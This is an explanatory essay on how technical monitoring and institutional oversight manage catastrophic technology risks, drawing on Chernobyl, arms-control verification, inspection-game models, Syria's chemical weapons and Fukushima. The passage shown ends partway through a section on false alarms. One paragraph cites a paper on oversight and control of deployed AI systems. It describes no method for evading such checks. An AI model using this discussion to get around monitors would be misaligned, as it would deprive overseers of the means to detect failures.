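# Technical monitoring and institutional oversight in managing catastrophic technology risks

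## What do monitoring and oversight each do?

Societies manage dangerous technologies partly through technical monitoring and partly through institutional oversight. Technical monitoring means collecting evidence about a technology or activity with instruments, measurements, records or software. Examples include seismometers near test sites, air filters, a factory's account of its plutonium and logs of a computer program's actions. Institutional oversight is the work of bodies with authority to set rules, demand access, judge conduct and impose consequences. Treaty organisations, regulators, inspectorates and courts each do some of this work.

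Monitoring and oversight matter most where nobody could repair the harm afterwards. A catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology, through accident, misuse or deliberate use, will kill or injure people on a very large scale, or do damage that spreads or lasts beyond the affected society's ability to repair it. No agreed death toll defines a catastrophe, and how far the harm spreads matters as well as how many people die. The nuclear accident at Chernobyl had killed 31 plant workers and firefighters by September 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986), but its fallout had spread across Europe, and West European governments estimated their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars.

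### Chernobyl, April 1986

The accident at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine began in the fourth reactor at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, according to Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident*. On 27 April radiation started to rise at some of the 25 gamma stations that Sweden had kept running since the years of atmospheric weapons tests. But the alarm came the next morning, when gate monitors at Forsmark, a nuclear power station on Sweden's east coast, sounded as employees left after crossing open ground. The managers found nothing abnormal in their own reactor buildings or stacks, but they declared an alert and sent nonessential staff home.

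The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives a detailed timeline of the next three hours. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. and convened its emergency task force at 10.30. At 12.15 the news reached the National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of air samplers designed to verify bans on nuclear tests. Its staff analysed a filter just taken from the Stockholm station, and the ratios between the radioactive substances on it showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. Wind paths, which the meteorological institute computed every morning, led back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. This ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. The radiation institute had these conclusions by about 1 p.m. Two of its staff, Jensen and Lindhe, recalled that autumn in *Monitoring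 the fallout* that suspicion first fell on the wrong plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden.

Sweden now knew roughly what had happened but could not get anyone to confirm it. According to the Kyiv Post, its embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe accident had probably occurred, and they denied it into the afternoon. Soviet television confirmed the accident that evening. The announcement, as reproduced in RFE/RL's *Breaking The News*, mentions a damaged reactor, help for the injured and a government commission, but gives no radiation figures.

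The evidence doesn't establish that Forsmark forced the announcement. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) is a translated working record of the Politburo's meeting that day. In it, Mikhail Gorbachev presses for a quick statement, and Anatoly Dobrynin remarks that the Americans will notice the explosion and the cloud anyway, but nobody mentions Sweden. At least one person in the room therefore expected foreign instruments to expose the accident, though how much this influenced the others is unknown.

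A Polish station at Mikołajki also picked up the cloud on 28 April, but the country's communist authorities at first concealed the accident, as Polskie Radio's *40 years on* (2026) recounts.

No convention obliged Moscow to give notice. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), explains that binding rules had long existed for ships and aircraft, but a power station stays inside one country, and governments had treated its safety as that country's business. Some European neighbours had bilateral agreements, and four Nordic countries had promised each other emergency help in 1963. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear body, had issued guidelines in 1985 on which events a state should report, but they were not binding.

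After the Chernobyl accident, governments drafted a binding text in four months. The IAEA's members adopted it on 26 September 1986, fifty states signed at once, and it entered into force on 27 October. Under the IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986), a state where an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and every state that the release may physically affect. It must give the accident's time, nature and, where appropriate, exact place, then promptly supply what it knows of the cause, the make-up of the release, the weather, its own environmental measurements and the protective steps it has taken. Each party also names a contact point that other states can reach at any hour. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* now lists 136 parties, including Russia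 and Ukraine.

The duty applies only to a release that has crossed or may cross a border and that could matter for another state's radiological safety. This trigger is weak because the state with the accident is the first to judge whether it has been met. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet delegation in Vienna, said that Moscow had delayed because it did not grasp the scale of the accident or see that contamination would leave the country. The Soviet Union could have used the same defence under the convention. It is plausible for the first day, when the Ministry of Energy was reporting that the fire was out and the core was cooling. It is harder to accept for 28 April, when the prime minister told the Politburo that the cloud had reached Vilnius the day before. The Netherlands had asked for a trigger that is easier to check, namely any accident that leads to an emergency response outside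 the plant's perimeter. The conference referred the idea to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The evacuation of the nearby town of Pripyat would have triggered the duty under that standard.

### From a rule to a response

The case contains six separate pieces of work, and most efforts to manage a dangerous technology contain the same six.

| Step | What it consists of | At Chernobyl | What usually carries it |
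|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | A body states what others must or must not do | Advice before the accident, a binding duty after it | Institutions |
| Observation | Someone records what is happening | Gate monitors, gamma stations, air filters | Instruments |
| Interpretation | Analysts work out what the record means | Ratios on the filter point to a reactor accident | Both |
| Attribution | Someone establishes who caused the event | Wind paths leave five sites; Moscow names one | Both |
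| Decision | A body with authority chooses what to do | Stockholm sets limits for grass and milk | Institutions |
| Response | People carry the decision out | Farmers keep cows indoors | Institutions, with instruments to check the effect |

The order of these steps can vary. In 1986 the binding rule came last, as a result of the other steps. Some steps also involve both instruments and officials. An inspector with a sampling kit, for example, uses her legal authority to enter a site and the kit to collect better evidence than the operator's word. Similarly, the Swedish air samplers were in place to detect a reactor accident because a government had earlier wanted to check compliance with test bans and had kept funding them.

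Sweden's efforts to protect its milk supply show most clearly how the steps depend on one another. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection set a limit for iodine-131 on the ground of 10 kilobecquerels per square metre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second), which it assumed would correspond to 2 kilobecquerels per litre of milk. Laboratories then measured grass samples, starting in the south, where the grazing season had just begun. Where the readings exceeded the limit, farmers kept their cows in the sheds. High readings in dairy milk were around 0.2 kilobecquerels per litre, a tenth of the 2-kilobecquerel level, which the institute credits to the grazing restrictions. Some of that margin came from caution and luck, since less of the fallout ended up on the grass than the institute had assumed, and most dairy cows were still indoors at the end of April. Still, the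 institute needed the readings to know which farms to restrict, and nobody could have told a farmer what those readings meant for his cows without the limit.

In Pripyat, the failure came after the radiation had been detected. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of Soviet documents, includes a secret letter to the Central Committee in which the journalist Vladimir Gubarev wrote that the radiation situation in the town "was clear within an hour". There was no evacuation plan, and the local authorities could do nothing without orders from Moscow. The first official report to the Politburo passed on the health ministry's view that evacuation was unnecessary. More dosimeters would not have helped much, because the people who had the readings lacked the authority to act on them and those who could act had been given a false account.

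An institution can also change what a measurement means by changing the limit it is compared with. On 8 May the Soviet health ministry raised the permissible exposure of the population tenfold, and in special cases up to fiftyfold, according to a protocol in the same collection. Relaxing limits in an emergency need not be dishonest; the Swedish institute also held that limits written for normal operation cannot apply automatically after an accident. But the Swedes published their levels, while the Soviet protocol was secret, so a Soviet citizen who obtained a reading could not have known which standard the state was applying.

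### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Arms control has its own terms for parts of this chain. Monitoring is collecting evidence. Verification is judging, from that evidence and other information, whether a party is keeping a rule. Enforcement is acting to stop or reverse a violation, or to penalise the violator. Under a nuclear test ban, recording a tremor is monitoring, concluding that it was a forbidden explosion is verification, and imposing sanctions on the state responsible is enforcement.

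The words are worth keeping apart because success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that a test ban draws a fairly clear line, since a state has either tested or not. The ban on biological weapons permits defensive work but forbids offensive work, and the line between them is unclear. Inspectors could watch everything in a laboratory and still disagree about whether it breaks the treaty. When the American strategist Fred Iklé wrote in 1961 that "detecting violations is not enough", he was referring to the gap between detecting a violation and enforcing the treaty.

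By these definitions the notification convention sets a strong rule but is weak in the other respects. It gives no body the task of judging whether a state gave notice in time, and it contains no penalties. Disputes can go to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of both when it joins. The best safeguard is that neighbours with detectors will know within days if a state has kept silent about an accident, though the text hardly mentions this. (It does offer IAEA help in planning a monitoring system to a state that has no nuclear activities itself and borders a nuclear state outside the convention.) Hans Blix, who then headed the IAEA, defended the treaty on the ground that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". In May, a Los Angeles Times editorial (1986) had expressed the same hope more modestly, arguing that a government determined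 to cover up an accident still could, but would know that it was violating an international covenant and would face condemnation.

Usage outside arms control is looser, and some writers treat monitoring as part of oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates oversight from control. Control acts before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, while oversight works at the level of policy or after the event, often by detecting and remedying failures. The paper calls the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight. This is close to the claim that institutions need monitoring, but it makes that need part of the definition of oversight. Using "monitoring" for the evidence and "oversight" for the authority makes it an empirical question whether one can do without the other, which cases can help answer.

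### Needed, enough, or replaceable

Stating that question precisely requires four more terms. Something is necessary for a result if the result cannot happen without it, and sufficient if it produces the result on its own. In a house protected by a smoke alarm and a fire brigade, the alarm is not sufficient to save the house, because it does not put out fires. Strictly, the alarm is not necessary either, since a neighbour might smell the smoke, but it is necessary that somebody notices the fire. Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other.

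An alarm and a fire brigade can be both substitutes and complements. Suppose the brigade can save a house if it arrives within twelve minutes of the first flame. If the alarm sounds after four minutes and the drive takes seven, the brigade arrives with a minute to spare. If the fire station moves and the drive takes nine minutes, the brigade arrives after thirteen minutes and the house burns down. An alarm that sounds after three minutes would save it. Within that range, earlier detection makes up for a slower response. But no alarm can make up for a thirteen-minute drive or a brigade that never comes, and even a brigade next door can't help until someone knows about the fire.

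Whether monitoring and oversight are enough also depends on their purpose. A smoke alarm alone may be enough to get sleeping people out of a house, even if the house burns down. Similarly, after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Sweden's own instruments and authorities could protect its milk but could not put out the reactor fire.

The thesis being tested is that technical monitoring and institutional oversight are each necessary for managing a catastrophic technology risk, and that neither is sufficient. The fire brigade example shows that a good deal of one can still be traded for the other at the margin. The rival view is that enough of one can replace the other. In one version, certain detection would make states and companies behave without a treaty or an inspectorate. Dobrynin's remark gives this some support, since in April 1986 the prospect of being found out was already having an effect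 before any duty to give notice existed. In the opposite version, strict rules would leave little to detect. Chernobyl's reactor lacked the steel and concrete containment that was standard at plants in West Germany, France and Switzerland. If a regulator had insisted on one, Sweden might have had much less fallout to measure, but someone would still have had to check that the containment was there and sound.

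Chernobyl doesn't settle which of these views is right, because monitoring and oversight were both present in some places and failing in others. The thesis that both are needed would be weaker if we found a danger that people had kept under control for years by measurement alone, with no body able to compel anyone, or by authority alone, with no way to check what anyone did.

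## Why is detecting a danger not enough to stop it?

Around 1960, many people in the arms control debate hoped that good enough instruments would keep states from cheating. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and experts argued over the smallest underground explosion that a seismometer could tell from an earthquake. Fred Iklé thought they also needed to ask what would happen after a violation was detected. He took up that question in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in "After Detection—What?", published in the journal Foreign Affairs in January 1961.

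Iklé considered detection from the violator's side. A government thinking of cheating compares its gain with what will happen once others find out, and being found out need not harm it. As Roberts quotes him, even a very high probability of detection won't deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Better seismometers do little to change that expectation. A state can discourage a reaction by making it look too dangerous, for example by threatening war. It can circumvent sanctions by finding other buyers for its oil, and absorb them if its leaders decide that the weapon is worth the hardship.

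### What a violator has to fear

The RAND memorandum considers four possible consequences of a detected violation: world opinion's reaction, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further.

Iklé wrote that world opinion was impotent, partly because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would impress a cautious government more than an adventurous one. They would also be hard to keep up, because the injured country would not want to risk its other long-term policies over a past violation. He doubted that they would work without military sanctions behind them.

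Restorative measures have a different weakness. Under a test ban, the obvious one is for the injured country to resume its own tests. A violator who is caught then ends up no worse off than without a treaty, and one who isn't caught ends up ahead. Iklé described the cheater's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than before, give a country a reason not to cheat. As punishment, he had in mind a lasting change of policy in which the injured country stops relying on negotiated restraint and builds up its forces.

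Punitive measures also hurt the country that takes them. It has to pay for weapons and accept a more dangerous competition, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". The measures deter cheating only if a potential violator believes beforehand that the other side will make this sacrifice, even though letting the violation pass would by then be easier. Iklé doubted that democracies could make that believable.

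Forty years later Roberts asked whether Iklé's pessimism still held. Much had improved. Iklé had written about one proposed treaty, but by 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with their own review conferences, commissions or inspectorates. Sanctions had become more multilateral, and governments could aim them at particular companies. In 1992 the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, each with a veto) had declared they would treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to peace.

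Other changes had made it harder to respond to violations. The injured party is obvious when a treaty has only two parties, but a violation of a treaty with more than a hundred may threaten only a few neighbours. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's violations and East Asian states little in Iraq's. Restorative measures also made less sense than before. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and wasn't going to rebuild its arsenal just because Russia had kept one. Many allies no longer trusted American evidence, although Roberts added that governments may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

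Iraq was Roberts's main example. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council agreed that Iraq must give up its unconventional weapons, and for several years it backed its inspectors. Then some permanent members began to put renewed oil trade first. Meanwhile, American officials hinted that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein had gone, even if the inspectors found Iraq free of banned weapons. Sanctions that stay in place whether or not a state complies give it no reason to comply. When Roberts wrote, the Council had created a second inspection commission, but it had not yet sent anyone into Iraq.

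Roberts treated it as established that Iraq was still in violation. American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles of the banned weapons, which complicates his example. A state strong enough to act alone can respond without first getting the facts right, so failing to respond to a detected violation is only one of the ways a regime can fail.

He concluded that the setting had changed fundamentally but the problem had "changed hardly at all". He found few cases in which others had brought a violator back into compliance, except where the violator's government had changed. A partial exception is the large radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, in breach of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that Moscow later corrected the violation.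 But it did so under Gorbachev, when the Soviet leadership wanted better relations with Washington for many other reasons. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a historical study from the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington think tank, examines Krasnoyarsk alongside Iraq, North Korea and Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles to answer Iklé's question. North Korea's nuclear programme, and later Iran's, have kept that question open.

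### The deterrence condition

A little arithmetic makes Iklé's argument more exact. Suppose that a violation is worth G to the violator if nobody responds effectively. An effective response takes the gain away and leaves the violator worse off by L than if it had complied. Let d be the probability that others detect the violation, and r the probability that an effective response follows once they have. The violator then loses L with probability d×r and keeps G the rest of the time, so its expected payoff is

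(1 − d×r) × G − d×r × L.

Complying pays zero. Violating is therefore a bad bet when d×r is greater than G/(G+L).

With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the violator's expected payoff is 1 − 5×d×r, which falls to zero when d×r reaches the threshold of 1/5, or 0.2.

| Probability of detection (d) | Probability of an effective response (r) | d×r | Violator's expected payoff | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
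| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | +0.525 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.50 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | −0.125 | No |

If a monitoring system catches 95 per cent of violations but only one detection in ten leads to a response, only 9.5 per cent of violations are acted on. A system that catches half of violations does better if half of its detections lead to a response, since 25 per cent are then acted on. Perfect detection would raise the first system's figure only to 10 per cent, and it wouldn't help at all if no response ever followed.

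With the same numbers, monitoring and oversight are complements in the sense that improving either one lowers the violator's expected payoff more when the other is stronger. Raising d by ten percentage points lowers that payoff by 0.25 if r is 0.5, but by only 0.05 if r is 0.1.

But within limits, an increase in either d or r can also make up for a decrease in the other. If d falls from 0.5 to 0.4, raising r from 0.5 to 0.625 keeps the product at 0.25. If r is below 0.2, however, even perfect instruments cannot bring the product up to the threshold, and the same is true of perfect courts or councils if d is below 0.2.

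Iklé's complaint about restorative measures also follows from the formula. If the response only puts things back as they were, L is zero and the threshold is 1. Because d×r cannot exceed 1, cheating never has a negative expected payoff, however good the monitoring is.

In practice, r is the product of the probabilities of several steps. Suppose that investigators name the culprit in 80 per cent of detected cases, the responsible body acts in half of those, and its action works in half of the cases where it acts. Although each step succeeds at least half the time, r is only 0.2. With d at 0.95, the product of d and r is 0.19, just short of the threshold.

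The d and r that matter in the formula are the violator's own estimates, so a secret sensor doesn't deter anyone, while a bluff might. The formula also treats d and r as separate, but clear evidence can make a response more likely. This is the best argument for spending more on detection even where the response is weak, since a photograph or a laboratory result can shame a hesitant government into acting. Whether it does depends on politics, and the Iraqi case suggests that it often doesn't. A heavier penalty lowers the threshold. With d at 0.95 and r at 0.1, a penalty of about ten times the gain would be enough. But heavier penalties also tend to hurt the punisher more (Iklé's double sacrifice), so raising L may lower r.

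### When inspectors can choose as well

So far we have assumed a fixed probability of detection, which is roughly right for a seismometer that runs day and night. But an inspectorate decides each day whether and where to inspect, and those it inspects try to predict its decisions. Game theorists have studied this contest since the arms control debates of the 1960s (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995).

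In the simplest version, an operator chooses whether to violate a rule, and an inspector chooses whether to inspect. An inspection costs the inspector c. It always detects any violation and averts the damage D that the inspector would otherwise suffer from it. The operator gains G from an undetected violation and loses L from a detected one.

| | Operator violates | Operator complies |
|---|---|---|
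| Inspector inspects | Operator loses L, inspector loses c | Operator gets 0, inspector loses c |
| Inspector stays away | Operator gains G, inspector loses D | Both get 0 |

If the inspector always came, the operator would always comply, and the inspections would waste money. If the inspector then stopped coming, the operator would start to violate, and inspections would be worth their cost again. The only stable outcome, or equilibrium, is for each side to act at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

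The operator is indifferent between complying and violating when the inspection rate is G/(G+L), the same threshold as before. The inspector is indifferent between visiting and not visiting when the cost of a visit, c, equals the expected damage it averts, which is the violation rate times D. The violation rate is therefore c/D.

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 4, an inspection cost of 1 and possible damage of 20, the inspector inspects 20 per cent of the time and the operator violates 5 per cent of the time. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the inspection rate falls to 10 per cent, but the violation rate stays at 5 per cent because it depends only on the inspection cost divided by the possible damage (c/D). The operator fears the heavier penalty, but the inspector knows this and inspects less often, until violating is as tempting as before. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives,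 less crime*, calls this the strategic incentive effect, meaning that each side's incentives change only what the other side does.

The result that penalties make no difference assumes that both sides calculate perfectly and hold exactly the right odds. In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) replaced these players with limited numbers of simulated citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers is doing better. Chance eventually leaves everyone in each population behaving the same way, and high penalties make crime more likely to die out. Penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime also suppressed it, while intermediate ones worked least well. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty made no difference. The model isn't a basis for setting real fines, but it shows that the paradox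 comes from one account of how people choose and isn't a law of enforcement.

Under the standard assumptions, the violations persist because the inspector can't commit to keep inspecting. Suppose instead that it could announce visits on slightly more than 20 per cent of days, chosen at random, and everyone knew it would keep its word. Violating would then have a negative expected payoff every day, so the operator would always comply. In the example, the inspector's average cost would fall from 1 per day to a little over 0.2, because it would pay only for the visits and suffer no damage. The heavier penalty would also become useful again, because it would cut the inspections needed to deter the operator from 20 per cent of days to 10.

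Von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves a more general version, building on earlier work by Michael Maschler. The inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a longer period and decides when to go using a "roulette wheel", a random device whose odds the operator can verify. The operator acts legally while any visits remain and violates at every opportunity once they run out. The operator can't make a matching commitment, because that would mean announcing that it intends to break the law. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada apply the same principle to safeguards, where the inspectorate tells the inspected party its procedures beforehand. They find that under reasonable assumptions the party complies even when false alarms are possible.

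An institution can supply this kind of commitment. Once everybody complies, each inspection looks like a waste, and an official who can decide day by day has a strong incentive to skip it. A statute that fixes the number of inspections, a budget set aside for them and a random draw that no manager can overrule all weaken that incentive. But a legislature can repeal the statute, and a long run of clean inspections is a standard argument for cutting the budget.

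The inspector must also want compliance. Andreozzi's *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (2004) finds that stronger incentives for inspectors can produce more violations, even when the inspector can commit to an inspection rate. Such problems can arise when a condition of von Stengel's proof fails, namely that the inspector prefers a law-abiding operator to a violating one at the announced inspection rate. An inspectorate that earns a bonus for each violation it catches, and doesn't suffer the damage itself, may prefer a violating operator. It would then do best to inspect slightly too rarely to deter violations, so that it could keep collecting bonuses.

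A commitment to inspect also cannot replace a response. The calculation assumed that every violation the inspector finds leads to the penalty. If only one in ten does, the inspector would have to visit on 200 per cent of days to reach the threshold of 0.2, which is impossible. The commitment to punish therefore has to be as hard to reverse as the commitment to inspect. The Security Council provides little such commitment, since its permanent members decide each case afresh and any one of them can block action.

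Deterrence is only one reason parties comply. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in a textbook on verification, observes that inspected parties behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Many would probably comply even with fewer inspections, because they have no use for what is forbidden or because they value their reputation. The condition matters for the few who are tempted to break the rules.

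### Syria: named but not stopped

The Syrian government under Bashar al-Assad was one of these. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, on 14 September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta and while the United States was threatening air strikes. According to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, the government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, and all the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 were later destroyed. For a few months, then, the government faced a response that it feared and thought likely, and it gave up a large arsenal.

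Syria didn't give up all its chemical weapons, and the attacks went on. In 2014 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, set up a fact-finding mission. The mission could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the United Nations and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. It held the Syrian government responsible for chlorine attacks on the towns of Talmenes, Sarmin and Qmenas and for the use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the mechanism's mandate, and it ceased to exist in November 2017.

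Russia has no veto in the OPCW. In June 2018 the organisation's members voted to give it the power to attribute attacks, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports that named the perpetrators in seven cases. The most recent concerns Kafr Zeita, where a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name. The team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force was responsible, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks*. The report was published on 20 January 2026, more than nine years after the attack and a year after Assad's government fell.

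In the meantime, the international response to Syria's violations was irregular. The European Union imposed sanctions on officials and scientists, and the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention in 2021. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack. A year later, the Syrian air force attacked the town of Douma with chlorine, as the OPCW's team eventually concluded, and the United States, Britain and France responded with more strikes. For a government fighting for its survival, the possible gain from using chemical weapons was large. Nobody can say how many more attacks there would have been without the international response, but it clearly didn't raise d×r above the threshold needed to deter the Douma attack.

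The OPCW had also known for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete. From 2014 onwards it reported a total of 26 unresolved issues, but it could do little to resolve them while the government controlled access to the sites. After December 2024 the new authorities let the inspectors in, and the organisation has kept a continuous presence in the country since November 2025. In May 2026 its experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's representative said there were more than seventy, along with raw ingredients for sarin. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reports that in August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were unfilled casings, according to Defence24, and 19 of the 26 issues remain open.

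*«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that a Syrian minister told the OPCW's annual conference that Damascus had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents on the old programme by November 2026. This history closely fits Roberts's 2001 remark that compliance seldom returns without a change of government. The years of attribution may still prove useful, because the new authorities say they want to hold those responsible to account, and a court will need to know who ordered what. But a finding that would not appear until 2026 could do little to deter a pilot in 2016.

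### When there is nobody to deter

Deterrence works on someone who weighs gains against losses and has something to lose. The Islamic State, which the OPCW found had used sulphur mustard in Syria, had no treaty rights to suspend and little lawful trade to cut off. A group whose members expect to die has even less to fear from a penalty. Penalties also have no effect on physical hazards such as corroding pipes and earthquakes.

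For these dangers a different condition applies, the one that decided whether the fire brigade could save the house:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm.

If no one ever acts, as happens after most satellite alerts about methane leaks, the left side is infinite. This corresponds to r = 0 in the deterrence condition.

The time until the harm also depends on what people are trying to prevent. Once sarin is in the air, its victims have minutes, so an investigation can at most help prevent the next attack. On 11 March 2011, Japan's seismometers registered a great earthquake off the coast within seconds, and the largest tsunami wave took about fifty minutes to reach the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. That was enough time for people to reach high ground, but far too little to raise a seawall or move the emergency generators out of the basements. Those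 measures required a warning years earlier, which had been given.

### Fukushima: three years' warning

The Japanese parliament set up the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which reported in July 2012. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared the site for a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the ground around the four oldest reactors lay 10 metres above sea level. In 2008 the company's engineers calculated that a great earthquake off Fukushima, which a government research body had said in 2002 was possible, could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 15 metres, flooded the buildings and cut off almost all power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

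TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption behind the calculation. They asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it, and left the plant's defences unchanged while they waited. The company reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

Not knowing that figure doesn't excuse the regulator. According to the inquiry, the regulator and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of electricity. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce this risk, but gave it no specific instructions to do so. In 2006, following new guidelines, the regulator had asked all operators to recheck their plants' safety against earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO was due to finish in June 2009, but the inquiry found that it had privately postponed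 the date to January 2016.

Those dates matter for the time condition. TEPCO detected the danger in 2008, the decision was still pending in 2011, and on the company's own schedule even the recheck would not have ended until 2016. In Pripyat, the people with the readings lacked the authority to act on them, but at Fukushima TEPCO had both the estimate and full authority over its own plant. No regulator was willing to set it a deadline. The inquiry blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO and called the accident "manmade".

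The risk of waiting can be estimated even when the date of the harm is unknown. The managers might say that they were simply unlucky, since nobody in 2008 could have known that only three years remained. But suppose that the yearly chance of such a wave was 1 in 500. The chance of at least one in the eight years from 2008 to 2016 would then have been about 1.6 per cent. A manager with a budget to defend might understandably accept that risk, but it is much harder to justify a regulator accepting it on behalf of everyone who lives nearby.

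People still disagree about whether action in 2008 would have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court rejected claims for damages against the state. It reasoned that the earthquake and tsunami were much larger than the 2002 assessment had implied, so a seawall built to the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept the water out. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that a wall combined with watertight buildings could have saved the plant.

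The parliamentary inquiry identified another missed opportunity that didn't depend on predicting the wave. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American nuclear regulator ordered power stations to have equipment and procedures for keeping the fuel cool if they lost large parts of a plant to fire or explosion. The Japanese agency learned of these measures but didn't pass them on to TEPCO. The inquiry concluded that the accident might have been preventable if the agency had done so and TEPCO had adopted the measures.

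## Who decides what an uncertain signal means?

TEPCO's managers knew about the 15.7-metre figure but doubted it and asked for more study. Most signs of danger leave room for such doubt, because harmless events can look like dangerous ones. A small earthquake shakes the ground much as a small nuclear test does, and a plutonium account can come up short through measurement error alone. Instruments supply the evidence, but someone has to decide how strong it must be before anyone acts. That decision is part of verification, not monitoring.

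### Missed violations and false alarms

A monitoring system can miss a real violation or raise an alarm over something harmless. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the system flags. With a given sensor, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

Explosions and earthquakes produce different seismic waves because an explosion pushes outwards on the rock all around it, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. If the two send equally strong waves through the deep Earth, the explosion tends to produce weaker waves along the surface. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report that in Nevada the difference averaged 0.8 units on the logarithmic magnitude scale, which means the earthquakes' surface waves were more than six times as large.

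Individual events vary around these averages. Suppose a typical earthquake scores 0, a typical explosion scores 0.8, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 (an invented figure). An analyst has to choose a threshold and treat every event that scores above it as a suspected explosion.

| Where the analyst draws the line | Explosions missed | Earthquakes flagged |
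|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 0.1% |

Moving the line reduces one type of error but increases the other. Only a better sensor or method of analysis can reduce both. If the standard deviation fell to 0.15, a line at 0.4 would miss about 0.4 per cent of explosions and flag about 0.4 per cent of earthquakes.

With the original scatter, a line just below 0.47 catches 95 per cent of explosions and flags 1 per cent of earthquakes. How often the alarms are right also depends on the base rate, the share of monitored events that are real violations. If 1 event in 1,000 is an explosion, then 100,000 events include 100 explosions, and the system flags 95 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the 99,900 earthquakes, or 999. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are right, about 9 per cent. If 1 event in 10 were an explosion, the same system's alarms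 would be right 91 per cent of the time.

The absence of an alarm is much more informative. Among the 98,906 events that the system passes as harmless, only 5 are explosions.

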